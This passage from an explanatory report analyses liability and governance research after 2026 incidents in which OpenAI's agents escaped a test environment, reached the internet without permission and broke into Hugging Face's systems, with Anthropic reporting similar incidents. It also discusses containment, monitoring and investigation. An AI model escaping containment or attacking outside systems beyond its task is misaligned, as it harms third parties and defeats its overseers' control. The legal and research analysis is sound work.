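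OpenAI has called the breach "a serious incident" and the suit "completely without merit".

### What section 1714.46 changes

LASST also relies on section 1714.46 of California's Civil Code (Assembly Bill 316), which took effect on 1 January 2026. Under this section, a defendant who developed, modified or used AI that allegedly harmed the plaintiff may not argue that the AI "autonomously caused the harm". OpenAI therefore cannot defend itself by saying that the agents chose on their own to attack Hugging Face.

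The section removes a defence, but it doesn't prove any part of the plaintiff's case. If OpenAI says that none of its employees knew about the access, it is denying that it acted "knowingly", which LASST has to prove. LASST needs the court to treat the agents' knowledge as OpenAI's, and the section contains no rule for doing so. Defendants can still argue that the harm was unforeseeable, that their conduct didn't cause it, or that other people share the blame, which in this case might include the users who exposed their login details.

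The section's wording creates another problem for LASST because it refers to harm "to the plaintiff". The agents broke into Hugging Face's computers, while LASST lost staff time, and OpenAI can argue that LASST chose to spend it. If Hugging Face sued for negligence, the section would help it more, because OpenAI would have to defend its own decisions about testing and monitoring instead of discussing how independent the agents were.

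*Anthropic Flags AI Agent Liability Risks as OpenAI Faces Hacking Lawsuit* (Kovacs, 2026) reports that Anthropic has warned that liability for autonomous AI remains an open legal question.

### Attorneys general, the FTC and later suits

State attorneys general have some advantages over LASST. Many consumer-protection laws let them sue without showing that the state itself lost anything, and they can demand documents before filing a case. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) reports that Alabama's attorney general sent OpenAI a subpoena about the breach in the last week of August. Other attorneys general asked the company to preserve internal documents. A subpoena could produce the instructions and staff messages missing from the published reports.

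States' lawsuits so far mostly concern harm to ChatGPT's users. Florida, which had sued OpenAI in June, asked the court on 28 September to stop the company from developing new models without independent oversight. On 14 October Arizona, Arkansas, Idaho, Iowa, Kansas, Montana, Nebraska and West Virginia each sued OpenAI. Bernard and Hendrix (2026), in *Another Week of Lawsuits Piling Up at OpenAI*, found large identical passages in these complaints, which the states had coordinated through the same lawyers. The states allege that ChatGPT coached users to harm themselves or others. They also asked for an order stopping OpenAI from developing self-improving models unless it can ensure that those models are aligned with human values, according to Hindustan Times' *Nonprofit groups sue OpenAI, Google, Anthropic, Meta and SpaceX's AI division*.

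The Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which enforces a national ban on unfair and deceptive business practices, confirmed on 30 September that it was investigating OpenAI, Anthropic and other AI companies over possible harm to consumers. A break-in at another technology company is not an obvious example of either practice. The commission would have a more familiar case if a developer had misled customers about its security. Cyprus Mail notes that American authorities have brought such cases against companies that later suffered breaches.

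On 12 November, four nonprofits including Public Citizen went further and asked the San Francisco court to halt development of the most advanced models at OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta and SpaceX's AI division. They also rely on the Unfair Competition Law and argue that the companies' practices amount to a public nuisance. Bot Mutiny's *Nonprofits Sue OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta to Freeze Frontier AI* (2026) reports that, as of 13 November, no defendant had filed a response and no court had ruled on the claims. Florida's request was also still pending when Hindustan Times reported on the new suit.

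### Whether a repeat would be easier to foresee

Calo expects OpenAI to benefit from being first, because it could point to the lack of any precedent. He says later defendants could not do the same, since proving that someone could have anticipated such a breach "shouldn't be so hard now that it's begun to happen".

The breaches that Anthropic disclosed do not test this prediction. Anthropic found them by searching old records after OpenAI's announcement, so it had not ignored the warning from Hugging Face when they occurred. OpenAI's own record is a better test. Its August report, published after Calo's comment, shows that agents had reached the internet without permission in May and that an internal team had noticed. By Calo's reasoning, the escape of 8 July was already a repeat for OpenAI, though the attack on an outside company's production systems was a serious escalation. OpenAI's claim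 that it had no precedent is therefore weaker than it looked in July.

A known danger also raises the amount of care the law requires. Suppose a breach would cost other people $20 million. If a reasonable developer would have estimated the yearly chance at 1%, the Hand formula requires it to spend up to $200,000 a year on precautions that would prevent the breach. If the events of 2026 would raise that estimate to 10%, the limit rises to $2 million. A company that repeated OpenAI's test in the same way after reading the August report would be much closer to recklessness.

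Calo's point is weaker for the other elements. A second breach wouldn't show that a missing monitor caused it, or make a financial loss count as property damage. Under the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act, the plaintiff would still have to prove intent.

### Whether one laboratory's accident warns the others

News of an accident at one company can be part of what a reasonable developer elsewhere should know. OpenAI publicly warned that the lessons of this incident "extend to the entire AI industry" and that many other models would soon have similar abilities. Other laboratories had some notice even earlier. METR's *Frontier Risk Report*, published shortly before, documented dozens of cases of agent misbehaviour across all the major AI companies, according to The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident METR urges independent root cause investigations*.

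A warning counts for more when the other company does similar work. A laboratory that tests its models' hacking skills now has good reason to check that its agents are offline, monitor their reasoning and decide in advance who can stop a test. If it skipped these steps and its agents attacked someone in 2027, a jury would have little sympathy if it claimed to be surprised. The firm behind the hospital's scheduling agent would learn much less from the same reports. They might prompt it to limit which systems the agent can reach, but they don't cover rare referral formats.

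Notice of a danger helps a plaintiff only if the company could reasonably have done something about it. Axios' *AI's agent containment problem is getting harder* (2026) reports that laboratories can no longer guarantee containment, and that researchers don't expect better security controls alone to prevent similar incidents. A developer could therefore concede that a breach was foreseeable but argue that it took every reasonable precaution. The plaintiff would then have to show that running the test at all was careless, which is hard when the test is meant to find out how dangerous a model is. Weil's comparison with keeping wild animals is meant for this situation.

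The nonprofits that sued in November conclude instead from the same facts that the companies should stop. They allege that the companies "know there is no reliable method to control their AI systems", according to CBS News' *Anthropic, OpenAI and other AI developers can't control their own tech*. Such knowledge would make future breaches easier to foresee, but it wouldn't show that every use of an advanced model is unreasonable. A court could more easily accept the narrower claim that a developer that can't reliably contain its agents should not give them hacking tasks unless someone with the authority to stop them is watching.

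## Research agendas on governing accident risk

The breaches of 2026 raised questions that a court cannot answer alone, such as which precautions reliably keep an agent inside its test environment. Researchers collect such questions in research agendas. An agenda defines a problem, divides it into questions and, ideally, states what would count as progress on each. Agendas help students choose projects and funders decide what to pay for.

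The best-known research agenda is the list of unsolved mathematical problems that David Hilbert presented in 1900, which Ziosi, Plueckebaum and colleagues cite as a precedent in *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* (2026). Mathematicians could settle most of Hilbert's problems with a proof, but few questions about accident risk can be settled so conclusively. Ziosi and colleagues warn that some of their own problems are persistent challenges that will always need managing. An agenda on accidents is therefore most useful when it describes the evidence that would change a decision, and few agendas do.

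### The main agendas

Dafoe (2018), in *AI Governance*, divided the field into three clusters: what AI makes technically possible, how companies and states compete over it, and which institutions would ideally govern it. He concentrated on extreme risks, such as a great-power war or superhuman systems that don't share human values, so the agenda offers little to researchers studying everyday uses such as hospital scheduling. He chose these risks partly because his readers already gave priority to extreme stakes, and added that he wasn't necessarily calling such disasters likely. He also declined to rank his questions.

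Arnold and Toner wrote specifically about accidents, for American policymakers. They recommended that the government help companies share information about accidents and near misses, pay for safety research, develop standards and tests, and work with other countries, possibly including China. The value of each proposal depends on a question that research has to answer. For example, sharing accident reports is worthwhile only if it prevents some accidents.

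*Research Agenda for Sociotechnical Approaches to AI Safety*, by Curtis, Iyer and colleagues, grew mostly out of discussions at a 2023 workshop in Berkeley. It tries to connect AI safety researchers, who worry about losing control of powerful systems, with AI ethics researchers, who study problems such as bias and privacy. The two groups have often disagreed. The participants dropped ideas that had little support or that nobody was available to discuss in depth, so the agenda may omit important topics.

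A separate agenda on corporate governance covers how the companies that build the most capable models assess risks, report incidents, design committees, train staff and define what senior managers are accountable for. Comparing companies could help answer some of its questions, such as whether risk committees that meet more often are more effective.

A list of eighteen open questions about advanced AI gives the fullest description of what progress would look like, because it pairs each question with something to build. One question is how to contain a large group of possibly hostile agents. The first goal is a simulation that contains 1,000 agents 99.9% of the time, and the next is to contain 10,000 agents 99.999% of the time. If a laboratory ran one test a day, it could expect an escape about every three years at the lower standard and every 270 years at the higher one. But OpenAI's agents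 escaped through a flaw that nobody knew about, and a simulation might not include such a flaw.

Agendas have become more specialised since 2025. Ziosi and colleagues organise theirs by the usual stages of risk management, from planning to mitigation. They sort problems by whether experts lack scientific consensus, AI practice conflicts with established risk management, or companies fail to do what experts agree on. They leave out reporting and monitoring, which Sidhu, Scholefield and colleagues (2026) cover in *Open Problems in AI Incident Governance*. Partnership on AI's *Preparing for AI Agent Governance* lists 12 main questions and 45 narrower ones about AI agents.

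In *Future Frontiers for Research in Law and AI*, O'Keefe, Maas and Tay (2025) of the Institute for Law and AI (LawAI) choose research questions by looking for proposals that anticipate likely problems, allow progress despite uncertainty, suit people with different expectations about AI, and would greatly reduce some of the largest risks. For 2026, the institute planned to emphasise "radical optionality" (LawAI, 2026), meaning policies that preserve flexibility while the future of AI is uncertain. Its publications also include a May 2026 research agenda on AI in the executive branch and the rule of law.

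| Agenda | Scope | Typical question | Method | Intended users |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dafoe | Extreme risks worldwide | How can states avoid a race that sacrifices safety? | Broad survey of politics, economics and security | Scholars, policymakers, philanthropists |
| Arnold and Toner | Accidents with existing or near-future AI | How can government learn when and how AI fails? | Fictional scenarios, mostly based on real events | American policymakers |
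| Curtis and colleagues | AI together with the people around it | How can parts with no obvious flaw cause harm together? | Workshop discussions | AI safety and AI ethics researchers |
| Corporate governance | Frontier companies | Which decisions should a risk committee control? | Comparison with industries such as finance | Companies and regulators |
| Eighteen open questions | Future agents that learn and coordinate | Can anyone contain thousands of agents? | Proofs, prototypes and simulations | Engineers and theorists |
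| Ziosi and colleagues | Risk management for frontier AI | How should a company define a general-purpose model's intended use? | Literature review, stage by stage | Developers, regulators, standards bodies, auditors |
| Sidhu and colleagues | Failures after deployment | When does one incident end and another begin? | Comparison of laws, archives and reporting forms | Regulators, archives and companies |
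| Partnership on AI | AI agents | What evidence do policymakers need before regulating? | Literature and discussions with partners | Policymakers and researchers |

Four practical questions recur in these agendas, though the wording varies: how to share incident data, what counts as reasonable care, how to test a system before release, and who should investigate when it fails.

### Sharing incident data

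In 2021 Arnold and Toner suggested a government repository of AI accident reports. They wanted policymakers to explore ways to get companies to contribute, including keeping commercial details confidential, setting a common format and requiring reports of certain incidents. They based the idea partly on the centres through which companies warn each other about cyberattacks.

The EU and three American states have since passed laws requiring some incident reports, and in early 2025 the OECD published a common reporting framework. According to the AI Incident Database, that framework led two standards bodies, ETSI and ISO, to start work on incident standards. Sidhu and colleagues report that New York adopted California's definition of a "critical safety incident" in the final version of its law.

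The reporting forms still serve different purposes. The European Commission's template initially calls for a description of what went wrong and its probable cause, and leaves the definite cause for a final report. The OECD's form has detailed categories of cause from the start, while CSET proposes attaching technical documents about the system. A regulator can use a short report to decide where to look, and a hospital could probably complete one in a day, but an outside engineer could rarely find the cause from it.

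Sidhu and colleagues found no widely adopted system for tracking AI near misses. They also cite a study of generative AI cloud services in which people, rather than automated monitors, reported 38.3% of the incidents, so a scheme that relied on automatic alerts would have missed them.

The evidence doesn't yet show that reporting makes AI safer. *Post-Deployment Accountability in AI Governance* (2026), which analyses 1,123 records from the AI Incident Database, says it is unclear whether accountability mechanisms work once an AI system has caused harm. To study the benefit of sharing incident reports, researchers could warn some companies about a particular failure earlier than others and count how often each group repeats it. Deliberately delaying a warning about a serious danger would be wrong, but researchers could use differences in timing that arise anyway, for instance when one state's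 reporting law takes effect before another's. They would also need to know how many companies had the weakness to begin with.

### A standard of care

Curtis and colleagues divide research on liability into three kinds. The first describes how existing law applies to AI and how agencies enforce it. The second predicts how courts and regulators will apply old rules to new cases. The third designs tools and policies, such as audit logs that help establish cause, or standards that a developer must meet in advance to limit its liability.

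Lawyers have made considerable progress in describing the law. In July 2026 the UK Jurisdiction Taskforce, a group of legal experts, published a statement on when people who didn't mean to cause harm with AI may still be liable under the law of England and Wales. It concluded that existing law is flexible enough to deal with AI, according to Enyo Law's *Liability in the Age of AI* (2026). When the draft appeared, Pinsent Masons' *Liabilities arising from use of AI explored by UK experts* noted that it was not binding on courts. In the United States, the American Law Institute is looking for solutions to the problems of foreseeability and causation, according to Insurance Business' *Who is liable when AI goes rogue?*

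Proposals for setting the standard in advance differ in how much weight they give an outside check. Digital Watch's *Who Watches the Watchers* describes a proposal by the organisation Fathom for governments to authorise independent bodies to verify AI systems. Approval by one of these bodies would create a presumption that the developer had met a heightened standard of care, and an injured person could try to rebut that presumption. California's SB 813 gives an audit less weight, since it only lets a court consider it as evidence.

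The Future Society's *Serious AI Incident Prevention & Preparedness* reports the ideas of 36 experts who met in London in December 2025. The ideas include minimum duties for each company in the chain from developer to deployer, and possibly strict liability for serious accidents where proving fault is impractical. The experts did not reach a consensus on these ideas.

To apply the Hand formula, a court also needs to know how much each precaution reduces accidents and what it costs, which legal analysis cannot determine. The classification by Ziosi and colleagues would help a little. An injured person would have a strong argument if the company had left out a precaution that experts agreed worked, but the company could more easily defend its choice as reasonable if experts disagreed about the precaution.

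A dated list of open problems could be useful evidence. A jury could use it to see what researchers knew in February 2026, without relying on an expert who has since learned the answer. The list could help a developer prove that nobody knew how to detect a particular defect. It could also hurt the developer, because a company that knows a problem is unsolved can keep its agent away from tasks where that problem could kill someone.

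### Testing before release

Arnold and Toner found no standard way to test real AI systems for accident risk. They wanted Congress to fund a National AI Testbed, to be built by the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), with shared data, code and environments where companies and agencies could stress-test their systems. They also complained that government and industry were spending billions on AI research and almost none of it on safety.

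In 2023 NIST published a framework for managing AI risk, which guides a company's procedures but does not provide a test. Partnership on AI wants policymakers to write detailed rules only after gathering evidence from testbeds and from "sandboxes", in which companies try new systems under a regulator's supervision. It argued that policymakers had time to prepare because reliability and security problems were slowing the adoption of agents. The breaches of 2026 weaken that argument because they happened during companies' own tests, so slow adoption by customers would not have prevented them.

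Singapore AISI's *Singapore Consensus 2026* (2026), whose steering committee includes researchers from Canada, China, Singapore and the United States, has principles on validating a system before deployment, monitoring it while it runs and being able to interrupt it. Treating testing as one safeguard among several seems right, because tests often miss rare failures.

A standard calculation shows why. If a system completes *n* independent trials without a failure, the highest failure rate still compatible with that result, at 95% confidence, is about

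3 / *n*

To show that the hospital's agent dangerously misranks fewer than one patient in 100,000, the developer would need about 300,000 trials without such an error. At 200 operations a night, the hospital would take four years to produce that many rankings. The developer could use old records from many hospitals, but the calculation holds only if the patients in those records resemble those the agent will rank.

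Researchers need to compare test results with what happens after release. They could run the same tests on several scheduling agents, track the agents in hospitals, and check whether those with better scores caused fewer errors per thousand patients. If the scores did not predict errors, a good score would be weak evidence of due care in court.

### Who should investigate

Curtis and colleagues want investigators to study both an AI accident and the people and organisations involved in it. They suggest adapting Leveson's Systems-Theoretic Accident Model and Processes, a method from safety engineering that treats accidents as failures to control a whole system. An investigator using it would look for broken parts and for harmful relations between parts with no obvious flaw. They add that companies must prepare the necessary records before an accident happens.

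Their agenda doesn't settle who should investigate. According to The Future Society, the government institutes that study advanced AI have the most technical expertise but no enforcement powers. If they gained those powers, they could lose the voluntary access that companies now give them to unreleased models. Regulators have enforcement powers but often lack the expertise to use them well. The Future Society proposes formal channels between the two, so that an institute could explain a failure and a regulator could act on it.

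Investigators have gained some experience since then. METR and Redwood Research examined the Hugging Face breach inside OpenAI, and Anthropic agreed to a METR investigation of its own four incidents. These cases show that outsiders can investigate when the company cooperates. *Incident Analysis for AI Agents* lists obstacles that remain even with cooperation, including a shortage of technical expertise and developers that keep data briefly or not at all. If the hospital agent's developer deleted its logs after a week, an investigator arriving a month after the death might find nothing to examine.

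Two investigators might also reach different conclusions about the same accident. Researchers could test this by giving several groups the same logs and copy of a model, then comparing the causes they found. Frequent disagreement would be a reason to publish the evidence as well as the conclusion. The results would also show how much a court should trust a single expert.

### Turning a question into a study

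Whether dated safety records reduce hindsight bias is a broad question that can be turned into an experiment. In these records, a developer explains its testing choices before release. A study has to specify the case, the comparison and the size of the effect it could detect. The following trial is an illustration with assumed results.

All the participants would read about the hospital's scheduling agent, whose developer never tested it on the rare referral format. One group would decide, before hearing of any accident, whether reasonable care required that test. Two other groups would learn that a patient had died and decide whether the developer had been negligent. One of these two would read a record from two months before release, in which the developer estimated how often the rare format would occur and explained why it had skipped the test. The other would read the same explanation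 in a statement the company wrote after the death, so that only the document's date would differ between the two groups.

Suppose 57% of those who read the later statement found negligence, about the same share as in Kamin and Rachlinski's drawbridge experiment, and the dated record lowered this to 45%. For an 80% chance of detecting such a difference at the usual 5% significance level, the number of people in each group would have to be about

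*n* = (1.96 + 0.84)² × (0.57 × 0.43 + 0.45 × 0.55) / 0.12² ≈ 270

The 1.96 comes from the significance level and the 0.84 from the 80% chance of detection. The products in the second bracket measure how much individual verdicts vary, and 0.12 is the difference between the groups. Three groups of 270 make 810 people, far more than took part in the drawbridge experiment. Even then the estimate would be rough, since an observed fall of 12 points would have a 95% confidence interval of about 4 to 20 points. If the record lowered findings only from 57% to 50%, the researchers would need about 790 people per group for the same chance of detecting the difference.

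The record might reduce findings of negligence by making jurors more lenient rather than more accurate. The group that judged before the accident provides a check. If 45% of that group thought the test was necessary, the record would have removed the effect of hindsight. If 55% thought so, hindsight would have hardly affected the verdicts, and the record would have made jurors too forgiving.

The researchers should also include a careless developer, whose document calls the rare format dangerous and gives no good reason for skipping the test. A useful record would reduce negligence findings against the careful developer but not against the careless one. If 80% of jurors found the careless developer negligent whatever the date on its document, the researchers would need about 440 people in each of four groups to detect this difference, or about 1,770 in total, plus those who judge before the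 accident.

Real jurors also discuss the case. With juries of six and one verdict from each, the basic comparison of two groups would need 540 juries, or 3,240 people, so it would make sense to start with individuals and pay for juries only if the record appeared to work. If the record lowered findings against both developers equally, careless companies could use one to look careful, and legislators would have a reason not to reward companies for keeping one.

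### Limits of the agendas

Researchers can run a mock trial without any company's permission, but much of the other work depends on data that companies hold. The AI Incident Database says the field is probably at an impasse and that companies need to bring their legal and engineering departments closer together. This is sensible, since an engineer may want to publish a failure that a lawyer wants to keep confidential, but the company would still decide whether to publish it. Without access to internal records, researchers have to rely mostly on the press-based archives.

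Funding also influences which questions people study. Schmidt Sciences published its research agenda, *The Science of Trustworthy AI* (2026), with a call for proposals. It welcomes projects that don't match its questions exactly, but researchers who need grants will still read the list closely. The agenda covers technical research, so researchers planning a mock-jury trial would probably need funding from elsewhere.

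People also move between the institutes that write about AI companies and the companies themselves. GovAI's *Annual Report 2025* says people from its programmes went on to Google DeepMind, the US Senate and the UK AI Security Institute. Such moves help research reach people who can use it. They also give researchers a reason to avoid offending future employers, though the report contains no evidence that any have done so.

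Much of the legal work concerns the United States. LawAI's American team covers liability and insurance, while the workstreams listed for its European team are the AI Act and a German AI safety institute. It makes sense to study American tort law because many frontier developers are based in the United States and plaintiffs are already suing them. But Europe's revised product liability rules will help answer questions that American cases cannot, such as whether forcing companies to disclose evidence helps victims prove their claims. Researchers could compare claims under the old and new rules if they start collecting them now.

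The oldest disagreement is over whether to focus on extreme or everyday harms. It affects, for example, whether a reporting law covers only the most capable models or also a hospital's scheduling agent. Some of the experts in London wanted companies to plan for serious accidents before releasing a system, because certain harms cannot be undone. Others thought such requirements were speculative and burdensome, and preferred to build up rules from actual incidents.

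Everyday accidents happen often enough to study, so they are the best cases for testing reporting forms, investigation methods and safety records. A hospital network could find out within a few years whether sharing reports of near misses reduced scheduling errors. The results might not apply to a catastrophe, which could have different causes and leave no time to learn from a smaller accident. But nobody should rely on a reporting system to prevent more serious accidents if it can't prevent repeated scheduling errors.
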